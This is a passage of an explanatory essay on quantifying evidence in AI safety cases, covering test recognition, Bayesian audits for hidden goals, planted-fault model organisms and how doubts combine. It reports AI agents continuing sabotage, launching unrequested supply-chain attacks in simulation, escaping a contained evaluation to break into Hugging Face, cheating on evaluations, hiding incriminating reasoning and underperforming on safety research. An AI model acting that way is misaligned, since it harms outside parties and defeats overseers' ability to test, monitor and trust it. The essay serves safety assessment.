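If the company's agent recognises half of its tests, both the rate estimate and the ceiling double, just as they do when a monitor misses half of the failures. If it recognises 99% of the tests, both are multiplied by 100. These corrections assume that recognition does not depend on how dangerous the task is. If the agent recognises every test that offers a tempting opportunity to do damage, clean results set no ceiling on what it would do with a real opportunity.

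Recognising tests can also create a false trend. Suppose an old agent and a new one each misbehave in 1% of the tests they don't recognise and in none of the others. If the old agent recognises 10% of tests and the new one 60%, their measured misbehaviour rates are 0.9% and 0.4%. The new agent looks more than twice as safe, although the two differ only in how often they recognise tests.

AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution in interpreting these results because models are becoming more aware of tests and its evaluations cover few kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7 may have continued no sabotage because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests.

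Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a trend this mechanism could explain. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also voiced awareness of a test more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%. If every such run was clean only because of that awareness, the difference would give Astra about 7% fewer flags, far less than the 53% observed. When OpenAI left out all tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

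Both calculations count only the suspicions a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. This makes the trend less certain, though still credible.

### Astra's unrequested attacks in simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of whether models would attack systems outside their assigned task. AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

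GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on an outside software supplier in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

In these simulated exercises, without classifiers, Astra completed such attacks between four and five times as often as Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the difference may be due to Astra's greater ability. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about its behaviour on real systems. AISI was running further experiments on this.

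The comparison doesn't hold for every kind of overreach. OpenAI's system card describes a related test in which the model works on extremely hard security problems and can cheat by attacking part of the test's infrastructure. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Any general claim that Astra respects boundaries better or worse than Sol would conflict with one of these two results.

The first reason the 29.2% is not a deployment rate is that AISI chose a situation likely to provoke the behaviour, and nobody knows what share of real tasks resemble it. Suppose the company's agent attempted attacks at the same rate on such tasks. It would attempt about 35 a year if one in a million of its tasks were similar, and about one every 29 years if one in a billion were. The classifiers might stop some of these attempts.

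The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's card, published before AISI's own announcement, gives a different count from AISI's evaluation. It reports 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Real people would also have responded differently from the simulation. Astra often asked for permission before acting, and a real customer might have refused. In the simulation, an automated reply told Astra to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

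AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. Real incidents in the previous months had made that more plausible.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, which was supposed to measure what they could do inside a contained environment.

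OpenAI's system card says that some of the hardest problems in a security benchmark were central to the incident. Agents may have a strong incentive to look for shortcuts on such problems. The same month, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

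Another assumption was that the agents were isolated from one another. OpenAI says that what it observed in the incident led it to study how agents with separate tasks find each other, exchange information and coordinate. The number of agents running at once is therefore one of the conditions that define a tested range, because even a million tests of one agent alone provide little evidence about how a thousand agents will behave when they can communicate.

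Anthropic found four similar incidents, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The company scanned its test transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe. AISI also discovered that agents in one of its own exercises had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI describes the exercise as a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs.

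These incidents weaken the reassuring interpretation of Astra's simulated attacks, that it acted only because it had correctly identified everything as simulated. In earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A tendency to attack only simulated systems is safe only if the model can reliably distinguish them from real ones.

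The incidents are strong evidence that such attacks can occur, but they don't show how often attacks would occur with ordinary customers, who seldom set impossible security exercises. They also show that a safety case has to cover testing itself, because a developer that runs powerful agents with their safeguards off is relying on its containment and needs evidence that the containment works. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and universal monitoring after the incidents.

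After the incident, OpenAI also created the test on the hardest security problems, in which Astra never attacked the infrastructure. OpenAI concedes that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. Tests based on past incidents are useful for checking whether a known failure has become rarer, but less useful for detecting new kinds of failure, which AISI calls an urgent and open technical question.

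### Tasks with no past traffic

Supporters of deployment simulation can reply that realistic replay narrows all of these gaps, because it uses real users' tasks, simulated tools that engineers can keep improving, and conversations that show few signs of being a test. The Astra card also reports that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in simulation and in production.

This argument is good when a new model does the same work as the old one with the same tools. But a replay can use only tasks that people gave to earlier systems. Once an agent can handle a week-long project or make payments, customers will send it work that isn't in the records. The records also can't show how a tool would respond to a command that no earlier agent has used.

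For Astra, OpenAI replayed only past internal tasks whose files and conversation it could reconstruct, which narrows the range further. Like the ChatGPT replays, the Astra replay regenerated only the final turn of each task, so it could also miss failures involving several agents. Simulated tools may also become less convincing as models improve. For Astra, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier study of Codex, although the two studies used different judges.

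A company can deal with this by limiting its claim to the tasks that replay covers and gathering new evidence for the rest. Suppose the invented agent gets a payment tool, and 2% of its tasks, or 2.4 million a year, will use it. Replay can support a forecast for the other 98%, as long as the new tool doesn't change how the agent handles them. For payments, the company has to write test tasks and then run a limited trial. If the agent makes no unauthorised payments in 20,000 payment tasks during the trial, the ceiling is 15 per 100,000 payment tasks, or 360 unauthorised payments a year. Until it has more evidence, the company could require customers to approve each payment, or cap payments at an amount that would make 360 unauthorised ones a year tolerable.

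## Claims about a hidden harmful disposition

The company can count unauthorised payments in a trial because every payment task gives the fault another chance to appear. Lasting harmful goals can't be counted this way because the company has one model, which either has such a goal or doesn't. A model with a harmful goal could behave well in every test and nearly every real task until it had an opportunity to act on that goal. A safety case for a capable agent therefore needs a claim about whether the model has such a goal, as well as claims about how often its faults occur.

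### A probability about one case

If a safety case says that an agent deletes a database once in a million tasks, anyone who watches enough tasks can check that frequency. The claim that the agent has no lasting harmful goal is about a single case. If the company puts the probability of such a goal at 1%, that figure is how much doubt remains given the evidence. It can't be the share of copies that have the goal, because every copy has the same weights.

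The 1% can be pictured as one model with a harmful goal among 100 models trained and tested like this one. A doctor who tells a patient that a disease is 1% likely can rely on hospital records of thousands of similar patients and their later diagnoses. No developer has a comparable collection of models whose goals are known, so nobody can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, as they can with forecasts of common faults.

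The test runs of one model are also not independent evidence about its goals. Repeating a blood test on one patient reduces random measurement error, but if the test doesn't react to that patient's disease, every result will be negative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a harmful goal, if the agent has one, would never affect its behaviour under the company's test conditions. More tests under those conditions could bring the probability that an audit finds the goal, if it exists, close to 80% but no higher. To exceed that limit, the company would need different tests or another kind of evidence.

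### One trigger, many copies

Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database on each task, independently of its other tasks. At 120 million tasks a year, it will delete about 120 databases, and almost certainly between 90 and 150. Another agent has a 1% probability of having a goal that would make it delete 12,000 databases in a year, and otherwise never deletes any. Its expected number of deletions is also 120, but the actual number will be either zero or 12,000.

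Those 12,000 deletions could also happen within hours. If a news event or a change to a popular tool triggers the goal in one copy, it may do so in every copy that meets the same conditions. Customers' backups would still help, but a company that plans to repair the agent after noticing the first few failures may not have time.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses whether the company's model Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own, distinguishes two forms of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single agent with the same harmful aims in almost every situation. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves harmfully only in certain situations. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous, because it gives a model more opportunities to cause harm and may let separate copies cooperate, but it is also easier to find. An audit is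 weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment, because the model may be genuinely harmless in nearly every situation the auditors try.

Anthropic expects its monitors to get more than one chance to catch a model that attempts something harmful. The argument assumes that the model decides roughly independently at each good opportunity. With many opportunities, the probability of exactly one attempt is then at most about 37%, so the model is more likely to make none or at least two. A shared trigger would break this independence and probably cause many attempts at once. Monitors would then have more attempts to detect, but people would have less time to respond.

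Anthropic also thinks a trigger could not easily spread from copy to copy unnoticed, because the copies communicate mainly through text that employees or monitors read. This argument is weaker for a trigger that reaches many copies separately from outside.

### What a clean audit changes

Let h be the prior probability of a lasting harmful goal and d the audit's detection rate. Assume for now that a harmless model always passes. A clean audit then means either that the model is harmful and the audit missed it, which has probability h(1 − d), or that the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − h. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a harmful goal after a clean audit is

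h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

With a prior of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the probability that the model has the disposition after an audit finds nothing is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. With a detection rate of 30%, it is 0.035/0.985, or about 3.6%, so the audit has only slightly reduced the original 5%.

| Prior | After a clean audit, d = 30% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
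| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

A model with a 20% prior probability of having a hidden harmful disposition is still more likely to have one after passing the best of these audits than an unaudited model with a 1% prior. The final probability is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for both the prior and the audit's accuracy.

Evidence for the prior is hard to get. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes, a developer could justify a prior of 5% after 18 similar models, all harmless. But the evidence that those models were harmless would come mostly from earlier audits and use without incident, which could also have failed to reveal a hidden goal.

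Some harmless models will also fail an audit. Suppose a model has a 5% prior probability of being harmful and the audit detects 80% of harmful models. The probability that a model is harmful after passing would be about 1% if no harmless models failed, but about 2% if half of them did, because passing would be less typical of harmless models. A failed audit can also be weak evidence. If 10% of harmless models fail, a model that fails has only about a 30% probability of being harmful.

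### Detection rates from planted faults

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they know are faulty. They train or instruct a model to have a particular fault, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

If auditors find all n planted faults, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the d for which dⁿ = 0.05. For 10 out of 10, this is about 74%. To support a detection rate of 90%, the auditors would have to find 29 out of 29, and for 99% they would have to find 299 out of 299. Reducing a prior of 5% to one in a million would take a detection rate of about 99.998%, so the auditors would have to find about 158,000 out of 158,000.

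If auditors find all ten faults in a test, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives them an 11 in 12 chance of finding the next fault of the same kind. An audit that finds nothing then reduces a 5% prior probability of a hidden harmful disposition to about 0.4%. If the chance of detection is instead at its lower limit of 74%, the remaining probability is 1.3%. A safety case that needs an upper bound should use the 1.3% figure and also allow for doubt about the prior.

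Anthropic has tested its own auditing methods in this way:

| Models with planted faults | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned, with human auditors | 1 of 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show odd behaviours, with an automated audit | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 variants, made subtly misaligned by realistic training | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants, trained to undermine Anthropic | 3 of 3 |
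| Most recent exercise, a model that put flaws into code under certain conditions | 0 of 1 |

The total is 15 of 19, or 79%, with a lower limit of about 58% at 95% confidence. The figure is rough, because the exercises used different auditors, methods and models, and researchers could raise it by planting more faults that are easy to find. It also leaves out a failure in the exercise counted as 1 of 1, where three of the four teams that examined the model found its hidden objective and one did not, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

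The exercises provide less evidence about false alarms. The auditors of the Sonnet 4.5 variants correctly passed two harmless models. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, a brief human review also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though less of it. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them.

### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, appear only in certain discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

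The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The last column of this table shows the calculated probability that a model has a harmful goal after it passes the audit. The calculation starts from a 5% prior and assumes that the auditor would detect a harmful goal at the same rate as it found the planted behaviour, and that harmless models always pass.

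| Audit | Success rate | Left of a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest type of model, average across tools | 22.2% | 3.9% |
| All models, ordinary chat access only | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Easiest type of model, average across tools | 51.3% | 2.5% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| Easiest type of model, best tool | 86.6% | 0.7% |

The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some models than in others, depending on how each model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type of model best resembles future frontier models, so a developer has no good reason to choose the 86.6% figure.

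A stronger auditor with more time would probably do better, but the scoring is generous. In a real audit, nobody can tell the investigator which of its ten guesses is right. Every AuditBench model also had something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms.

Repeating a weak audit may not reveal the faults it missed, because some faults are harder to find than others. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified one model behaviour, withholding information that might lead to harm to animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but identified deference to mistaken users in only 17. Suppose an audit finds half of all faults on average. If it has an even chance of finding each fault, five independent audits will together miss about 3% of them. If it always finds the same half, five audits will still miss 50%.

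### From planted faults to natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to a new model only if any fault it has resembles the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. But they also made these models reluctant to confess, which might make the planted faults harder to find than ones that arise by accident. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low.

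*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the way researchers plant a fault can also distort the result. The paper examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and they scored only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining with a different method recovered much of the loss.

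Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, on 19 models from another collection. It revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore look worse when tested on damaged models than it would on undamaged ones. Other training methods left traces in the models' activity that could make detection unrealistically easy.

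Suppose only half of the agent's possible harmful goals resemble the planted faults. If the audit finds 74% of those and none of the others, its overall detection rate is 37%, and a clean result reduces a 5% prior probability of a harmful goal only to 3.2%.

An audit can also overlook part of the evidence. Anthropic at first found only three of the four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests, because its search of about 141,000 transcripts left out some tests with internet access. Planting extra incidents in those transcripts could have measured how well the search found incidents there, but would not have revealed that some tests were missing.

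### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its risk update on 7 April 2026, when its staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily and a small group of customers had access. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to consider loss of control over the model as well as its possible misuse.

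The update's argument resembles Bayes' rule without numerical probabilities. Anthropic starts with a "moderately strong" prior belief that its training would not produce a model with coherent harmful goals, partly because earlier models had shown no sign of such goals in wide use. It gives this evidence less weight than before because the increase in capability was unusually large. Anthropic also found no training environment that appeared to encourage seeking power. Monitoring of the training showed no sign of unexpected coherent goals, and in a test, a key part of that monitoring caught about 90% of planted examples of cheating for a higher training score.

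The audit and internal use revealed one worrying pattern, in which Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic's monitoring also found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. This figure is a claim about frequency, and Anthropic saw no evidence that a hidden goal caused the behaviour.

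For the claim about the model itself, Anthropic considers three possible explanations of what it observed:

- The model has no unknown harmful tendencies.
- It has such tendencies and deliberately hid them.
- It has them, but the assessment did not bring them out often or clearly enough.

Anthropic thinks deliberate hiding is unlikely because Mythos Preview is poor at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never succeeded. The test may underestimate the model's ability to keep secrets, because the secret is in its instructions and it may reveal that more easily than a goal it had learned in training. Anthropic also can't rule out that the model performed badly on purpose, though it considers this unlikely.

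The update's main evidence against the third explanation is real use inside the company, which probably included opportunities for every kind of harm the update covers. The remaining risk comes mostly from new uses, such as those involving a tool the model has not had before.

Anthropic concludes that the first explanation is significantly more likely than the other two, and has "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The update calls the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", a judgement that also depends on monitoring and security. Anthropic rates the likely absence of a harmful tendency as only a moderate source of reassurance for five of the six routes to harm it examines, and as a weak one for the sixth.

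In an example with invented numbers, the prior probability that a model has a harmful disposition is 5%. A harmful model has a 10% chance of hiding its goal successfully and a 20% chance of never meeting a situation during the assessment that would bring it out. The detection rate is then 70%, and a clean assessment lowers the probability of a harmful disposition to about 1.6%. Better tests of secret-keeping would support the 10% figure, and more varied use would support the 20% figure.

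Without numbers, readers can't tell whether "moderate confidence" means 70% or 95%. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary, then corrected this to "very low" to match a later section. Readers can't tell from these words how large the change was.

### How reliable the assessment was

Alexa Pan, who writes for the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed the update in July 2026. Pan largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds only weak evidence that its assessment is reliable.

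Those judgements are compatible. If the prior probability of a harmful goal was 1%, the probability is still low after a clean audit, even if the audit would detect such a goal only 30% of the time. That conclusion depends mostly on the reasons for expecting training to produce a harmless model, rather than on the audit.

The update contains good reasons to doubt the detection rate. The named models in the planted-fault exercises were all older and less capable than Mythos Preview, and only one exercise involved extensive efforts to hide the fault. The most worrying behaviour in early trials of Mythos Preview appeared during real internal work, not in the planned tests. Anthropic also did not know how much risk the model posed when it first allowed staff to use it.

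The model that the audit missed in the most recent exercise is harder to dismiss, because its harmful behaviour appeared in plausible conditions that neither the audit nor Anthropic's current internal use included. Anthropic replies that a similar fault in Mythos Preview would therefore do no harm unless that use changed, and that its monitors do detect the missed model's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of using Mythos Preview in its present setting, but weaker support for the broader claim that it has no harmful disposition.

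Other developers' assessments have drawn similar criticism. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on Redwood Research's blog that Google DeepMind's safety reports for two Gemini 4 models don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control, although the reports call severe harm "highly unlikely".

Observed misbehaviour doesn't settle whether a model has a hidden goal either. OpenAI disclosed that Astra consistently performs worse on safety research than on capabilities research. Pan, again writing for Redwood Research, found this concerning but thought ambitious goals were an unlikely cause. By Bayes' rule, such a pattern raises the probability of a harmful goal only to the extent that the pattern is more likely under that goal than under other explanations.

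### Whether interpretability could support a stronger claim

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to work out how the model produces its behaviour. If researchers found a harmful goal this way and confirmed that it affected what the model did, they would have strong evidence that the model was not harmless. If they found none, the strength of the evidence for harmlessness would again depend on the detection rate. Interpretability could raise that rate most for goals that ordinary tests rarely reveal.

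Results so far don't justify a stronger claim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that internal measurements were a promising way to detect models that conceal their abilities, but were hard to trust. They had too few models to estimate a detection rate.

In AuditBench, access to internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model. It lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively against confessing. No internal tool matched the best prompting tools overall.

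One internal tool helped the agent find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two prompting tools helped it do so in 15 of 16. Another model wrote programs that faked success by including the expected test answers. The same internal tool pointed to programming problems in that case, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can uncover relevant evidence without helping an auditor reach the right explanation.

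Anthropic also used interpretability to suppress signals inside Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic treats this as some evidence that recognising tests was not the only reason the model behaved well. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only for that reason.

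Interpretability could support a stronger claim if it did well in larger blind trials. If auditors using it found 29 out of 29 planted faults and raised no false alarms on harmless models, the developer could claim a detection rate of at least 90% for faults of that kind. A clean audit would then reduce a 5% prior probability of such a fault to about 0.5%. The developer would still need a separate argument that a goal arising in ordinary training would be as easy to find as the planted faults.

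## Combining evidence of different strength in one safety case

Even if audits have reduced a developer's doubt about a hidden harmful goal to 0.5%, the developer can't claim to be 99.5% sure that its agent is safe. The safety case also relies on claims about the test tasks, the simulated tools, the monitors and the agent's permissions. If the conclusion depends on all of these claims, the doubts about them add up.

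### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated this effect for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases, in which reviewers check that the argument is sound before they estimate how probable its claims are.

The part they chose deals with new kinds of AI-assisted attack, which nobody can test for before release. It claims that the developer can detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

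- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day if the safety case no longer holds.

Each of these three claims needs a piece of evidence and a reason why that evidence is good enough. The argument also needs a reason why the three claims together establish the seven-day limit. It therefore has seven components and works only if all of them hold.

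If the components are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. When each has probability p, an overall confidence of 95% requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Alternatively, the developer can add up the doubts. The probability that at least one component fails can't be more than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, which is 7(1 − p). The overall confidence is therefore at least 1 − 7(1 − p), or 7p − 6. To guarantee 95%, the developer needs

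7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

By either method, the developer has to be about 99.3% sure of every component. If it is only 95% sure of each, multiplying the confidences gives 70%, and adding the doubts guarantees at least 65%. A complete safety case is much longer than this fragment, and with 100 components the developer would need to be about 99.95% sure of each.

Barrett and colleagues think that even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any claim in the fragment. In their illustration, they assumed the evidence made the three smaller claims 60%, 90% and 80% probable. Multiplying these by the values they chose for the other four components gave 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero.

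A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails, so a low figure doesn't mean the conclusion is probably false. For example, if detection takes two days instead of one, the developer can still meet the seven-day limit by updating the safety case in four.

These calculations also give lower figures to more thorough safety cases. Suppose two companies write safety cases for identical agents, and only one lists the assumption that its monitor works, giving it 97% confidence. That company gets a lower overall figure, although the other relies on the same assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the figure by hand to reward a more careful argument. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

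### When claims share a cause of failure

The product is correct only if the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but that method doesn't need it. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound on the overall confidence that holds no matter how the claims depend on each other.

In the cyberattack example, the same team may be responsible for detecting an attack, updating the safety case and taking the system offline, all on one budget. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of each of these three claims. If the claims are independent, it can be 73% sure that all three hold. If understaffing is the only thing that could go wrong, the claims hold or fail together, and the developer can be 90% sure of all three. The lowest possible confidence is 70%, which applies if no two claims can fail together.

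If the doubts about the three claims share a cause, the claims are more likely to all hold, because the developer has one source of doubt instead of three. But a developer that uses a figure above the guaranteed minimum has to justify its assumption about how the claims are related.

Predictive bounds are easier to combine than yes-or-no claims, because a company can gain confidence by accepting a wider bound. Suppose the monitor flags no destructive actions in a million test tasks, so the rate of destructive actions it would notice is at most 3 in a million. Suppose it also catches all ten planted actions, so it catches at least 74% of them in general. Each bound has 95% confidence. Together they put the true rate at no more than 4 in a million, but with a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. To restore 95% overall, the company can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the ceiling to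 5.3 in a million.

A company's claim that its agent has no hidden harmful goal is either true or false, so the company can become more confident in it only by finding better evidence.

### Separate evidence for the same claim

Weaker evidence strengthens a safety case when it gives a second, independent reason to believe the same claim. Suppose a company has two arguments that its agent won't delete a database, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

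The benefit mostly disappears if the arguments share an assumption. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and both arguments fail without it, the chance that both are wrong rises from 1% to about 5.3%. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving extra credit for a second line of evidence only if it relies on a sufficiently different mechanism.

A developer can get different evidence from the way it built the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that justify a release mainly on the grounds that the developer found no problems in the finished system. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly document how it removed training tasks that rewarded cheating. Even if the agent recognised every test, this record could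 support the claim that it has no harmful goal, though it wouldn't give a failure rate.

A second safeguard can do more than a second argument, because it reduces the fault rate itself. Suppose the million test tasks show that the agent attempts a destructive action at most 3 times in a million tasks. The engineers then provoke 3,000 attempts on mock databases, and the permission system blocks all of them. By the rule of three, it lets through at most 1 attempt in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives 3 destructive actions per billion tasks, or 0.36 a year, which is below the company's limit of one a year. If the company calculates each bound at 97.5% confidence to be 95% confident overall, the result is 0.54 a year, still within the limit. If it had tested only the agent, it would have needed 360 million tasks without a destructive attempt to show that it met the limit.

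This calculation assumes that provoked attempts are as hard to block as real ones. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has set the permissions wrongly, and the agent attempts deletions only where it notices the mistake. Every attempt then succeeds, and the ceiling returns to 3 in a million, or 360 a year.

If one task in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests, the company may have to assume a destructive attempt in every such task, or about 120,000 attempts a year. The permission system could then let through at most one attempt in 120,000. To show this, engineers would have to provoke about 360,000 attempts without one getting through. That is a lot of work, but an automated test could do it.

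OpenAI uses several layers of protection for the same reason. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, the company says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As a model gains broader access, its alignment and the controls around it become more important. But monitoring depends partly on the model, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may miss a plan the reasoning leaves out. A model that hides its aims could therefore defeat two layers at once.

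### A necessary step supported only by a trend

If a conclusion depends on a claim, no amount of evidence for other claims can make up for a lack of evidence for that one. Suppose the company's argument requires that the agent attempt no more than 3 destructive actions per million tasks, but its only evidence for this is that the new agent attempts fewer than the old one. The new agent could attempt fewer and still exceed 3 per million, and even a perfect monitor and perfect test records would not make up for the missing evidence.

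More trend claims don't solve the problem. If the new agent did better than the old one on ten different tests, the company could be almost certain that it is safer but still not know how safe it is.

The company can lay out its argument about destructive actions step by step and give the strongest form of claim that its evidence supports for each:

| What has to be true | Strongest claim available | Evidence |
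|---|---|---|
| The released agent is the tested version | Direct check, no forecast needed | Comparison of the two versions and their settings |
| Few customer tasks are unlike the tests | Predictive bound on their share | Random sample of tasks from a trial release |
| Simulated databases prompt destructive attempts as often as real ones would | None for destructive attempts, a rate estimate for common faults | Replay of the old agent's tasks |
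| The agent doesn't hold back when it recognises a test | Trend claim | Tests with more and fewer signs that they are tests |
| The monitor notices attempts | Predictive bound on its detection rate | Planted attempts |
| The agent seldom makes attempts | Predictive bound, if the steps above hold | A million test tasks |
| The permission system blocks nearly all attempts | Predictive bound | Thousands of provoked attempts |
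| The agent has no harmful goal that would lead it to evade the permissions | Probability about a single case | Audits and records of training |

The company can calculate a ceiling from this table, but two of the steps lack sufficient evidence. Nobody has compared destructive attempts in the simulated databases with attempts in real ones, and the evidence about recognising tests shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. The company should therefore state its result as a conditional bound: if the simulation is realistic and the agent doesn't hold back in tests, there will be at most 0.54 destructive actions a year, with 95% confidence. This makes clear to reviewers that the 95% doesn't cover doubts about either condition.

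The company could also redesign the product so that the argument no longer needs the weak steps. If the permission system is reliable enough to keep the product safe even when the agent attempts something destructive in every task, the agent's behaviour in tests doesn't matter. The permission system would have to fail at most once in 120 million attempts, which engineers could check with hundreds of millions of automated tests. However, the redesign suits only customers who never want the agent to delete anything.

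A rate estimate with a stated tolerance may be enough for misreported tools. The safety case can use this estimate alongside the much stricter claim about destructive actions, as long as neither relies on the other.

### The case for explicit risk estimates

Some researchers want developers to set a numerical risk limit and calculate whether a system meets it. Buhl and colleagues' objective, for example, limits the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contains a more detailed proposal. It summarises work with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on stopping people from misusing an AI assistant.

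The developer first assembles a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and estimates how much effort this takes. Because it is hard to test all the safeguards together, the team can test them separately and combine the results. The developer then uses these results, along with tests of what the AI can do and research on who might misuse it, in an "uplift model" to estimate how far the obstacles would discourage real attackers. The developer compares the estimated risk with a level it set beforehand. After release, it keeps updating the estimate, for example by paying people who report new ways around the safeguards, and strengthens its protections if the risk becomes too high.

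This approach lets everyone know before the tests which results would block a release, and it lets outsiders dispute each input separately. But some of the inputs may be little more than guesses. Suppose a developer assumes that 1,000 people a year will try to misuse its assistant, that 1% will persist until they get past the safeguards, and that 1% of those will cause serious harm. This gives 0.1 serious incidents a year. If each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 2.7. Reporting only 0.1 would suggest far more precision than the evidence allows.

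Supporters of quantification can reply that a verbal argument depends on the same guesses without showing them, and that with a rough calculation the developer can at least see which guess matters most. Barrett and colleagues support part of this reply. They found it difficult to quantify confidence, but thought that trying could improve the safety case.

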